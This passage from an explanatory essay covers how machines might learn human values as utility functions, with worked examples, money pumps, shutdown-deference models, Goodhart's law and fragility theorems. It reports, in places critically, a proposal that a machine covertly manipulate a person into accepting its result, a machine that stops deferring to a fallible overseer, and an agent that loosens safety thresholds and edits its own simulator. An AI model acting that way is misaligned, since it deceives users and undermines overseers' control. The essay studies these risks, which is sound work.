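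People's preferences don't always fit into levels. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, which Armstrong published before the agenda, has a method for values that refer to each other. The machine puts them in some order and adjusts each value's weight according to the values that come before it:

$$w_\sigma(v_j) = \max\Big(0,\; w(v_j) + \sum_{i \text{ before } j} w_\sigma(v_i)\, e(v_i, v_j)\Big).$$

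Here $w(v_j)$ is the original weight of value $v_j$, $\sigma$ is the order, and $e(v_i, v_j)$ measures how far the earlier value $v_i$ endorses or rejects $v_j$. The machine repeats the calculation for every possible order and averages the results.

Suppose the smoker believes both "I should always stick to my plans" and "I should never let plans rule me". Each has a weight of 1 and completely rejects the other, so $e$ is −1 in both directions. Whichever comes first keeps its weight and reduces the other to zero. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each value a weight of 1/2. If the first value had started at 3, the final weights would be 2.5 and 0.5.

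Averaging always produces an answer, but Armstrong says of the mathematics that "there is no real insight here". The average doesn't identify which belief the smoker would keep if she noticed the conflict. Calculating it exactly is also impractical for long lists, since ten values have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

### Wanting to be a certain kind of person

Weighted sums suit preferences about the state of the world. Someone who wants to reduce both poverty and the risk of human extinction may be content to put all their effort into whichever does more good. Armstrong contrasts this with wanting to be generous and to read interesting books. He would object if a machine arranged his life so that he never read again, however generous he became.

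He calls the second kind identity preferences. They concern who a person is or what they do themselves, and not just what happens. For example, he wants to understand black holes, which is different from wanting somebody to understand them. He suggests combining these preferences with a smoothed minimum, which depends mostly on whichever one is doing worst. With equal weights, one version for two utilities is

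$$\frac{u_1 e^{-u_1} + u_2 e^{-u_2}}{e^{-u_1} + e^{-u_2}}.$$

Suppose one life scores 10 for generosity and 0 for reading, while another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores ranks the first life higher, 10 to 8. Taking the smoothed minimum ranks the balanced life higher, because it gets 4 and the first gets almost 0.

The robot also has an identity preference. Suppose a second robot is sorting objects in the same room. If asked in advance, the first robot says it doesn't matter which of them does the work. But halfway through the session, it wants to have contributed at least as much as the other robot. It cares mainly about its own score until it catches up, and once it is ahead, it no longer minds who scores next.

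One way to express this is to take the smaller of the robot's own score and the average of both robots' scores. Suppose each sorted cube is worth 6, and the first robot has sorted one cube while the second has sorted two. The smaller number is the first robot's own score, 6. It rises to 12 if the first robot sorts another cube, but stays at 6 if the second robot does. Later, when the first robot is ahead by 18 to 12, the smaller number is the average, 15, and the next cube adds 3 whichever robot sorts it. Smoothing makes the change between these two situations gradual.

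The robot's answers before and during the session lead to different utility functions, so the machine needs a rule for choosing between them. Armstrong suggests that the robot may have a meta-preference for the views it will hold later. If the robot wrongly predicts that those views will match its present ones, the machine would follow the meta-preference and correct the prediction. If the robot has no such meta-preference, the designer has to supply a default.

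Unlike a sum, a minimum also requires a meaningful zero on each scale, such as the least amount of reading that the person would find acceptable. Adding 10 to every score for reading makes no difference to a comparison of sums. But in the example above, it changes the scores of the first life to 10 and 10 and those of the second to 4 and 14, so the smoothed minimum now favours the life without reading. Least squares recovers only the gaps between scores, so the zero points have to come from another source.

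### What depends on the designer

The formula also requires choosing how to normalise each preference into $\hat{U}_i$. *Toy model piece #2* shows how much this choice can matter. In a world of 100 people, someone thinks that more smiling is always better but finds it creepy if 95 or more people are smiling. Utility under the first preference rises steadily with every smile, while utility under the second is flat up to 94 smiles and then falls steadily.

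Armstrong "somewhat arbitrarily" scales each preference so that its best outcome is 1 above its average. Most worlds are equally good under the second preference, so its average is very close to its best, and the scaling magnifies it enormously. In this example, the machine combines the preferences with a weighted sum. If the first preference has a weight of 1, the second needs a weight of only about 0.004 to keep the number of smiles at 94. Below that weight, the machine makes everybody smile.

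A designer could just as reasonably scale each preference so that its best outcome is 1 above its worst. The second preference would then need a weight of 0.06, about 14 times as much as before. With a weight of 0.01, one scale would lead to 94 smiling people and the other to 100, even though the person's preferences are the same.

Armstrong defends his choice by arguing that a preference against a few bad worlds should be able to rule them out without interfering much elsewhere. This is a good reason when those worlds are truly bad, but his choice gives the same boost to a strange, minor dislike. He also says the proper way to settle the example is to ask why the person likes smiles and finds universal smiling creepy. If smiles matter because they show happiness, and universal smiling is creepy because it suggests that something is forcing people to smile, the two preferences hardly conflict.

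The formula also uses each weight twice, once for the size of the gap and once for how much it matters to match that gap. Armstrong thinks these usually go together in humans, but they can differ. For example, the smoker may be completely sure that she slightly prefers mint gum to lemon. Suppose a preference for quitting has a weight of 3 and a preference for smoking has a weight of 2, and both compare the same two outcomes. Armstrong's rule puts quitting ahead by 1. If the weights determined only the size of the gaps, and every gap mattered equally, quitting would be ahead by 1/2.

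The weights may also be wrong. A reader of *Full toy model for preference learning* observed that people struggle to use a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and may not realise it. A machine that learns only from their answers cannot detect the distortion. Rewording the questions wouldn't help if people made the same error each time, because the standard deviation would remain small.

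Some conclusions hold across a wide range of choices. In the simplified model, the robot prefers the right bin to the wrong one under every scale and default weight considered here. Conclusions that depend on close trade-offs, uncompared outcomes or rare situations are much less secure. A designer could run the synthesis with several reasonable settings and see which rankings change, though this wouldn't reveal an error shared by all the settings.

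The finished function can also leave new cases undecided. For example, a robot that has learned to sort red cubes and blue eggs may later find purple cubes and purple eggs on the belt. It could ignore them, treat each one as partly a red cube and partly a blue egg, or sort them into two spare bins between the original ones. These policies differ only in how they handle the purple objects. Which policy is best depends on how the machine generalises, on the designer's defaults or on further meta-preferences.

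Later, the robot encounters objects unlike any it has seen, and it can press a button to stop them. If only the bins matter, the button is useless, because the robot can ignore the new objects without losing utility. If the belt penalties still apply, each object might count as a cube, and a cautious robot would give up as much as 7 units of utility to avoid it. The meta-preference that simplified the belt values therefore also removed the robot's reason for caution.

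### When a person rejects the result

Levels don't help with preferences about the finished result. Some people would rather have a moral theory that follows one principle completely than one that follows it 99.99% of the time. A compromise that gives their principle nearly all the weight still doesn't satisfy them.

A similar problem arises when the machine predicts how a person's values will develop. Suppose the smoker is equally likely to come to care deeply about her independence (a weight of 1) or to stop caring about it (a weight of 0). The machine gives independence a weight of 1/2, which matches neither future. If she also wants her values to agree with the machine's, the machine has a reason to push her towards 1/2. Armstrong notes that this may not be possible, and that she may consider it dubious.

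The most ordinary case is a person who doesn't like being told what to want. The smoker may reject the conclusion that she would prefer to quit simply because it came from a machine, and she might have rejected the opposite conclusion for the same reason. If this objection counts as one of her preferences, no result can fully satisfy it.

Armstrong proposes looking at how strongly she objects. If she would reject every result equally, her objection doesn't help the machine choose between them, so the machine can leave it out of the calculation. If she resents some results more than others, the machine can treat the difference as a penalty and weigh it against her other preferences. This seems right for the calculation, but she may still object to having her life organised around a result she rejects.

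She may also be right. The machine could have misread an answer, or averaged two reasons it should have added. It can't tell from a single "no" whether she is correcting a real mistake or just dislikes being told what she prefers. Showing her several candidate results, including some it has rated as wrong, would give it better evidence. If she rejected them all, that would suggest she objects to the process. A specific complaint about one of them would suggest that the machine had missed something.

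Armstrong suggests that people might be more willing to accept the utility function if they help construct it. The machine could propose a first version and refine it with the person's help. He also suggests that, if the result was known to be fairly safe, the machine might subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A reader asked why the machine shouldn't just let people change the result, since they would trust it less if they discovered the manipulation. This objection is strong, because the manipulation would also make people's later answers less useful as evidence.

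Even open cooperation can change what people want. Kanwal and Tran, who propose an approach called Constructive Alignment, argue that people form preferences partly through their interactions with technology, so a machine should account for how those preferences develop instead of treating them as a fixed target. If the smoker spends a month refining a description of her values with a machine, she may come to agree with the description because it has improved or because she has grown used to it.

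## Should the result be a single utility function at all?

A person may reject the utility function a machine has learned for her because she thinks the numbers are wrong, or because she doubts that any set of numbers could express what she values. Armstrong concedes in his agenda that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He aims for one anyway because he expects preferences in any other form to drift or to leave their owner worse off.

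### Stability, portability and lost value

Armstrong argues that utility functions tend to be stable in an agent that can rewrite its own goals. A machine that maximises a utility function would judge any replacement by its present function. A successor with different aims will usually do worse by that standard, so the machine keeps the function it has. Contradictory preferences do not provide this stability. Armstrong expects people to gain more control over their own minds, and he would rather start from a stable synthesis of their preferences than from an unstable one that changes until it happens to settle.

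Utility functions are also portable. If the smoker replaced her digital assistant, the new one would need only her utility function, not the years of records the old one had learned it from.

Keeping values fixed has a drawback, because many people see moral growth as part of who they are. The smoker may not want a machine to hold her at fifty to her values at twenty. Armstrong accepts that a fixed function can accommodate new skills and knowledge more easily than new values. A designer could let her values change within limits, but any change lowers utility as the present function measures it, so something has to constantly counteract the incentive to prevent change.

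In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong also claims that "if you don't have a utility function, you just lose value". The usual argument for this claim is the money pump, in which a trader exploits a person's preferences to leave her worse off by her own standards.

### Money pumps

Suppose the smoker prefers mint gum to lemon, lemon to cherry and cherry to mint, and will pay a cent to swap her gum for one she prefers. She starts with mint. A trader swaps it for cherry, then lemon, then mint again. She now has the gum she started with and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the swaps.

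Arguments like this support the conditions of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They proved that a person chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, if her preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, she prefers one or finds them equally good.
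- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** her preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities, so no outcome matters infinitely more than another.
- **Independence:** her preference between two gambles stays the same if both gain an equal chance of some third outcome.

Completeness is the most disputed axiom. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither and still not find them equally good, which philosophers call a preferential gap. If she did find them equally good, an extra €100 for staying would make her prefer to stay, but it may well not.

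A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose she plans to stay and has €100. The trader offers her a place in the other country in exchange for her place here and the €100, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer staying. He then offers to let her stay, but without the €100. She doesn't prefer moving to staying without the money either, so she may accept again, and she ends up where she began with €100 less. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a money pump to defend completeness, and uses completeness in his arguments for the other three conditions.

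This pump is weaker than the one with the gum, because her preferences permit each swap but don't require it. Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, replied that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up staying with €100, she refuses to stay without it. She therefore keeps the plan to move, which is no worse than the plan she started with. Sami Petersen developed this into a formal rule for sequences of choices that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

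The rule makes her choices depend on her past. If two people with the same preferences were both planning to move and were both offered the chance to stay without the money, the rule would let only the one who never had the €100 accept. Gustafsson's argument relies on a principle that rules this out, which is that a rational person should consider only the options still ahead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* takes Thornley's and Petersen's work as a reason to doubt that principle. A machine can easily keep a record of refused offers, so Armstrong's claim seems too strong. It holds for circular preferences, but not for every set of preferences with gaps. Many decision theorists require only that someone could fill the gaps without creating a contradiction.

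Coherence is also less informative than it sounds, since even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also cites a result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, agents cannot tractably make choices that satisfy all the coherence conditions. They have to approximate, so having a coherent utility function no longer guarantees that they behave coherently.

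### Reflective equilibrium

People can also make their preferences more coherent by thinking about them. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches when she has revised her preferences and principles until they fit together. Armstrong deliberately doesn't aim for it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he points out that someone with completely flat preferences, who doesn't care what happens, is already in equilibrium, and so is someone with very simple ones. Pushing the smoker towards coherence could remove her loyalty to old friends or her dislike of being told what to do, just because they make her preferences more complicated. He adds that if very different minds end up with similar values, the procedure must have discarded much of what it started with.

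Defenders of idealisation can reply that coherence is only part of the method. John Rawls, who gave reflective equilibrium its name, started from people's considered judgements and left out those they make when upset, frightened or likely to gain. A principle that conflicts with enough of the remaining judgements has to be revised or rejected. The smoker would never endorse indifference to everything, so she couldn't reach it this way. Rawls was writing about justice, but the same filter would exclude what she says during a craving. Armstrong's procedure counts the craving unless her meta-preferences reduce its weight.

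Convergence is not always a loss, either. If two people disagree about a medicine only because one has the facts wrong, they ought to agree once both know the facts. Armstrong's synthesis removes preferences that depend on false beliefs but keeps malicious ones, so a bigot's utility function would be bigoted. Anyone who thinks reflection would weaken the bigotry has another reason to prefer the idealised version.

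Armstrong worries that people's values may simply drift if they think for long enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats informed preferences as a partial solution, which works when a person changes her mind through learning or reasoning. It doesn't help when she changes her preferences by an act of will or adapts to an addictive environment. Her new preferences are then no better informed than her old ones, so the solution leaves a gap in the smoker's case.

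The example of flat preferences is therefore weaker than it looks, but the worry behind it is sound. When two of the smoker's commitments clash, coherence requires one to give way but doesn't determine which, so a machine that predicts what she would conclude on reflection must also predict which one would give way. The disagreement is also partly one of degree, since Armstrong would allow a person's values to be idealised if she strongly wanted that.

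### Four theses about preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects much more than completeness. It identifies four theses behind most alignment research:

- People's behaviour comes close to maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
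- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Its central objection is that people construct preferences out of reasons and values. It suggests modelling a decision in three stages. The smoker might first judge an evening at the bar by its effects on her health, friendships and budget. She then trades these off where she can, leaving a gap where she can't, and finally acts. A utility function keeps the result of the trade-off but not the reasons, so it gives little guidance about options she hasn't faced before.

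Reward functions have a further limit because they add up scores for single steps. If the smoker promised her daughter in March that she would quit, a cigarette in June breaks that promise, but a reward function can't account for this unless the description of June includes the promise. A utility function over whole histories can account for it, but is harder to infer because many more such functions fit her purchases.

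The paper proposes norms that suit an AI system's role instead of preferences. Journey-planning software can keep maximising a single score, because travellers are usually willing to trade time against comfort. A general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It wouldn't presume to know what the smoker wants, and it would help her understand her options in a hard choice without deciding which was best. It would respect her values even when they conflict with a passing request, let them change without manipulating them, and consider other people.

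This is attractive, but it leaves much open. If the smoker asks for cigarettes, a good assistant might remind her of her plan to quit and then order them, or it might refuse, or say nothing. The paper argues that society should settle such standards collectively. It also acknowledges that the assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, so the norms govern how the assistant uses that knowledge.

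Incomplete preferences could make such an assistant safer. Suppose it earns 1 point a day for planning the smoker's meals and 0.2 a day for helping her quit, because quitting is harder. If it maximises its total points, it has a reason to persuade her to ask for meal plans instead. Drawing on Thornley's work, the paper suggests giving the assistant complete preferences about how to carry out any given schedule of tasks, but no preferences between schedules. It would then do each task well and have no reason to steer her from one to another. It is still unclear how to engineer this at scale.

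### The charge against economics

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on utility maximisation.

The sample probably exaggerates the pattern. It includes only papers that cite at least one of four well-known works on training models with human preferences, including Christiano and colleagues', so preferences were likely to feature. The readers who assessed the papers agreed on about 85% of them when judging the use of preferences and utility, but on only 51% when judging whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing.

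Smart and colleagues blame the pattern on economic theory, which in their view treats people as self-interested individuals with stable tastes. They recommend drawing on anthropology, and cite David Graeber's suggestion that value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in some socially recognised form. The smoker's cigarette break may be how she keeps up a friendship at work, which a count of her purchases would not show.

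Some of these criticisms apply more to how economists fill in utility functions than to the functions themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't require selfishness, and a utility function can rank a friendship above any sum of money. The objection about meaning is harder to answer, because someone has to understand what the cigarette break is for before assigning it a utility.

### Forcing a choice

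Preferential gaps also affect the data, because most comparison forms require an answer. These gaps may be common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites work by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a machine that learns from such answers. A person sends the machine a set of choices, from which it estimates her utility function. It then finds an option she might prefer to the status quo. The machine can carry out the option, do nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she either accepts the option or switches the machine off and keeps the status quo.

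If the person always chooses what is best for her, the machine never loses by deferring to her. If she makes random errors and the machine is certain of her utility function, deferring is never the best move, because it only gives her a chance to err. Uncertainty about her utility function is therefore necessary to keep the machine under the supervision of a fallible person. The researchers simulated 1,000 cases with 30 error-prone choices in each, and a version of the machine that kept only its single best estimate of her utilities never deferred.

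Now suppose that she is rational but judges options by two utilities, with no fixed exchange rate between them. If a form makes her choose anyway, Benavoli and colleagues assume that she weighs the two at random, within a narrow range around a typical weight $t$. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the lead of option $x$ over option $y$ on each utility. The probability that she picks $x$ is then approximately

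$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\tau$ measures how much her weight varies and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability.

Suppose a course for quitting is 3 better than the status quo for the smoker's health but 2 worse for her peace of mind. With $t = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the formula gives $\Phi(1)$, so she picks the course 84% of the time. If the course were also 2 better for her peace of mind, she would pick it almost every time. Her answers vary only because her values conflict, but a machine that assumes a single utility function will treat the 16% of cases where she turns the course down as mistakes.

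The machine may then stop asking her. If it assigns probability 1 to the course being worth 0.5 more to her overall, enrolling her at once has an expected gain of 0.5. Deferring to her has an expected gain of only 0.42, because she might turn the course down.

The proposed remedy is to let the person say that she can't choose, and to have the machine keep both utilities. The machine would treat one option as better than another only when the utilities don't rank the two in opposite orders. Under this rule, deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, even for a machine that is certain of her utilities. In one demonstration, a program used 100 simulated choices, in which the person could keep more than one option, to learn how two hidden utilities ranked the options.

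The theorem supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. A machine with enough uncertainty might defer to the smoker even after learning from forced choices, so allowing gaps is only one possible remedy. The model also assumes that the weight she gives one value over another varies at random, but a craving shifts it in a predictable direction. If she answered "I can't choose", the machine couldn't tell whether she faced a real conflict of values or a passing craving.

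### Values that always come first

Benavoli and colleagues also propose dropping continuity for some instructions. Suppose a machine gets 100 points for obeying an order to shut down and 1 point for each task it completes. It will obey if 10 tasks remain, but not if 101 remain. Making the reward for obeying infinite doesn't help, because the scores would then no longer distinguish a good way of doing the tasks from a bad one.

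A lexicographic utility avoids both problems. It ranks options by obedience first and uses completed tasks only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean because no number of completed tasks can add up to one act of obedience.

This works for a command that is clear and easy to carry out, but it suits few other human values. The researchers note that a machine that puts "do not kill" first might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, since every drive carries a small risk of a fatal accident. If the smoker's health came first in this way, the machine could never let her have dessert.

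### Learning each value separately

Another approach keeps the values separate until the last step. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of named values. It presents a method that learns how well each course of action serves each value, and then how much weight a particular person gives each value.

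In their example, a driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability and chooses between two routes.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

She takes the highway, though it is worse on the value she considers more important. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the weights mean little without the units. If somebody measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve, the totals would become −4.6 and −4.8, and she would drive through the city with the same two-to-one weights.

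The method learns the scores from comparisons on one value at a time. For the smoker, it would need to know how much healthier one evening is than another, not which she prefers. If the comparisons give these differences exactly and a chain of them connects every example, a perfect fit recovers each score up to a constant. The method then applies IRL to the person's behaviour to find her weights.

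The researchers tested the method in two simulations. In one, which has 1,200 possible states, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism against saving lives no matter what. In the other, drivers cross a network of 714 road segments adapted from a map of Shanghai and care about fuel use, comfort and travel time. These values are correlated, which makes the weights harder to learn, because a route that saves both time and fuel doesn't show which the driver cared about.

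The simulated agents follow weighted sums because the researchers built them that way. The simulations can therefore test whether an algorithm finds weights that exist, but not whether people have such weights. The method also assumes that everyone understands the values in much the same way and that people choose rationally, given their weights. If it learned from the smoker's purchases, it would conclude that she gives little weight to health, the same mistake ordinary IRL makes. The result is still a single utility function, but its advantage is that the parts are labelled, so she could see the weight and dispute it.

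### Writing values down

Developers of language models also describe values in prose. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models each set out how the company wants its models to behave. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses Constitutional AI, one way to train a model on written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers, and the developers then train it on the revisions.

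Such a document is useful only if a model applies it to cases the text doesn't mention. The paper expresses doubt that self-criticism can teach a model to reason reliably about values, and reports that even strong models had difficulty matching human judgements on subtle questions of this kind. That evidence is from 2024 and is a poor guide to current models. The paper's concern about how to check a model's conclusions holds up better. Without a formal theory of such reasoning, developers can compare those conclusions only with human judgements, which are themselves fallible.

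If a document gives reasons as well as rules, a model might apply those reasons in new situations, which would answer part of the complaint that utility functions discard reasons. But a constitution or a model specification describes a good assistant, not the smoker. She could write her own document, but people leave a lot out when they put their preferences into words, as Ellis and Huang found with lotteries.

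Prose can also leave a conflict unresolved. Suppose a document tells an assistant to follow the user's instructions and to avoid harm. When the smoker asks for cigarettes, the first value favours ordering them, while the second gives the assistant some reason to hesitate. Adding that instructions usually come first would only partly resolve the conflict. The assistant would still have to reason through each case, whereas Armstrong's synthesis uses a formula.

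### The decisions that remain

Each alternative changes the four design decisions without removing any of them.

| Alternative | Behavioural model | Definition of a preference | Data | Synthesis rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several utilities with gaps | How people answer when they can't rank the options | Agreement among a person's utilities | Choices that allow "I can't choose" | Whether to ask, wait or act when the utilities disagree |
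| Separately learned values | People choose rationally, given their weights | A weighted total of scores on named values | Comparisons on each value, then behaviour | A weighted sum, in chosen units |
| Norms for a role | How a user's requests relate to her values | Evidence of her values, not the target itself | Judgements about good assistance, and the user's own words and actions | Which conflicts the assistant resolves and which it leaves to her |
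| Written values | How reliably instructions show what a user wants | Whatever the text counts as serving what people value | The document, training examples and instructions | Priorities in the text, then the model's judgement |

The synthesis rule is the hardest to avoid, because a machine can leave a conflict between preferences unresolved only while it can wait. Suppose the smoker's monthly cigarette order renews at midnight, and she doesn't reply when her assistant asks whether to cancel it. Letting the order renew favours one of her preferences, and cancelling it favours the other. A designer who has kept both utilities, or written both values into a document, still has to decide what the assistant does if she hasn't replied by midnight.

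## What goes wrong when a powerful system acts on an imperfect utility function?

Any utility function that a machine learns for the smoker will be partly wrong. Armstrong accepts that a real machine could only approximate his full synthesis, probably with many differences, but he still expects the approximation to rule out most disasters. Suppose a machine has learned that people dislike pain, and considers ending all human contact because relationships can hurt. Anybody can recognize that people don't want total loneliness, so a very capable AI should recognize it too. People also have general preferences, such as not wanting everyone killed, which would count against a terrible result that narrower preferences seemed to support.

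A reader of Armstrong's agenda objected that an AI can't use its intelligence to correct a utility function that a separate procedure produces and hands to it. Armstrong replied that the AI should aim at whatever the ideal synthesis would produce, and treat its own calculation as an approximation. His argument depends on the AI having that aim, because a machine that simply maximises a finished function could predict that the smoker would be horrified by a plan and carry it out anyway if the function gave her horror too little weight. Designers who want the protection Armstrong describes have to define the ideal synthesis and get the machine to pursue it, which is most of the original problem.

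### Goodhart's law

People who doubt Armstrong's argument usually appeal to Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the law with a choice among three outputs, and the smoker's case can be set up the same way. Suppose an assistant plans the smoker's evenings using a learned utility function that gives too much weight to avoiding cigarettes.

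| Plan | Starting probability | Learned utility | True value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walk with a friend | 49.95% | 6 | 8 |
| An evening of television | 49.95% | 4 | 5 |
| Locking her in until morning | 0.1% | 10 | 0 |

The assistant multiplies each plan's starting probability by $e^{k u}$, where $u$ is the plan's learned utility, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The number $k$ measures how strongly the assistant optimises.

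| Optimising power $k$ | Average learned utility | Average true value | Chance of locking her in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 9% |
| 2 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 85% |

A little optimisation helps her because it replaces television with walks. With more optimisation, the assistant mostly chooses the rare plan. The learned utility rises throughout, so an observer who saw only that column would think the assistant was improving.

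An imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to this result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere. It ranks every option correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Errors matter when they favour options that optimisation will select.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the harmful case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. Even if designers could write down the right objective, a trained model would depart from it because its capacity, data and training time are limited. It is hard to establish in general whether those departures are usually harmful. They also claim that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, which is easier to accept. At $k = 0.5$, nothing in the learned utilities indicates what will happen at $k = 2$.

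### The fragility theorems

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate a learned function has to be to rule out the worst outcomes. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function $g$ passes a test of similarity to the human value function $f$, then deploy the agent to optimise the world.

They define an optimiser as any process that moves probability towards states with high values under its target function. With no power, it changes nothing. More power never lowers the target's expected value, and as power grows without limit, the world almost certainly ends up in a state whose target value is arbitrarily close to the maximum. The assistant's formula above is one example.

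The agent's function $g$ is catastrophic if optimising it drives expected human value to its minimum in the limit. This must happen for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability. The function is $\eta$-catastrophic, a weaker condition, if expected human value ends up no higher than a threshold $\eta$.

The simplest results concern a finite set of states $X$. Both functions use a scale from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best imaginable. An agent passes the test if $g$ differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. Theorem 4.1 covers a human function that isn't constant and gives no state a perfect 1. A catastrophic function can then pass if and only if

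$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|}.$$

Changing the value of $f$'s worst state to 1 produces such a function. It is wrong about only that state, but it gives that state a higher value than any other.

Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Unnecessary turns delay the trains, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Catastrophic agent's value |
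|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states. With 20 switches there are more than a million states, and an agent could be right about all but one of them and still aim for the worst crash.

Theorem 4.2 allows for perfect states. If $f$ takes at least three different values and assigns the value 1 to $m$ states, a catastrophic function can pass the test if and only if $\beta \ge (m+1)/|X|$. Such a function has to demote all $m$ perfect states as well as promote the worst one. If 99 of 1,000 states were perfect, a test that allowed less than 10% disagreement would exclude every catastrophic function. People who consider more states perfect are therefore safer, but few people would consider a tenth of all possible worlds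 perfect.

In a continuous world, a learned utility function $g$ can be catastrophic even if it almost never differs from the true utility function $f$ by more than a small tolerance. Theorem 5.1 shows this for states drawn from a smooth probability distribution. However small the researchers make the tolerance and the permitted rate of larger errors, some catastrophic function meets both limits. It follows $f$ except for a thin spike at the worst state.

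The last result comes closest to Armstrong's weighted preferences. It assumes that human value increases with each of several attributes, and that the agent cares about the same attributes but may trade them off at different rates. Theorem 6.1 shows that an $\eta$-catastrophic agent is possible exactly when people value some efficient state at $\eta$ or less. An efficient state is one where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. For example, a restaurant agent that cares about customer satisfaction and the number of meals served might sacrifice satisfaction completely. An assistant that cares about the smoker's health and peace of mind would never give up either for nothing, but if it traded them off at the wrong rate, it could give up nearly all of one for a little more of the other. Driving human value to its minimum this way requires an unusual set of possible states.

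### What the theorems leave out

These results show that catastrophic functions can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their own spiked function as not particularly natural. Estimating the likelihood would require assigning each function a probability of resulting from training. A preference for simple functions is an obvious way to assign these probabilities, but its implications depend on the choice of programming language, as they did in Armstrong and Mindermann's work.

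The tests also measure agreement over a broad range of states, without giving extra weight to the state the agent likes best. The theorems concern unlimited optimisation, so they don't refute Armstrong, who described a machine that looks for its own mistakes. But they do show that a high rate of agreement with a person is poor evidence of safety.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to an argument about likelihood. They consider a capable agent that pursues a fixed objective concerned only with outcomes. Random behaviour is harmless in their model, much as an untrained robot just falls over. Competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal is disastrous. To stay above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, the learned reward must contain at least

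$$\frac{1}{a}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

bits of information about the true one. Here $a$ is the best chance a capable agent has, averaged over environments, of bringing about any one specific outcome, and $v$ is slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The second factor measures how far apart the two values are. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $v = 0.001$, it is about 4 bits. If $a$ is one in a billion, the learned reward needs about 4 billion bits. One comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion answers. Marklund and colleagues think realistic figures are far higher.

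Their proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extended version allows groups of outcomes with identical values, but still treats the groups as independent. Armstrong would object to this independence, because a preference such as "don't kill everyone" covers an enormous number of outcomes at once. The disagreement is therefore about how well a machine generalises from such preferences to situations nobody has described. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent that runs an electricity grid has to reduce outages and pass safety simulations. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator. A designer can forbid each trick after spotting it, but can't list them all beforehand.

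### Learned rewards under heavy optimisation

Even at more ordinary levels of optimisation, selecting harder for a high reward score can make a language model's answers worse. In a common method called best-of-$N$, a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger $N$ means stronger optimisation. On a set of school mathematics problems, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy first rose and then fell as $N$ increased. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that this pattern is remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

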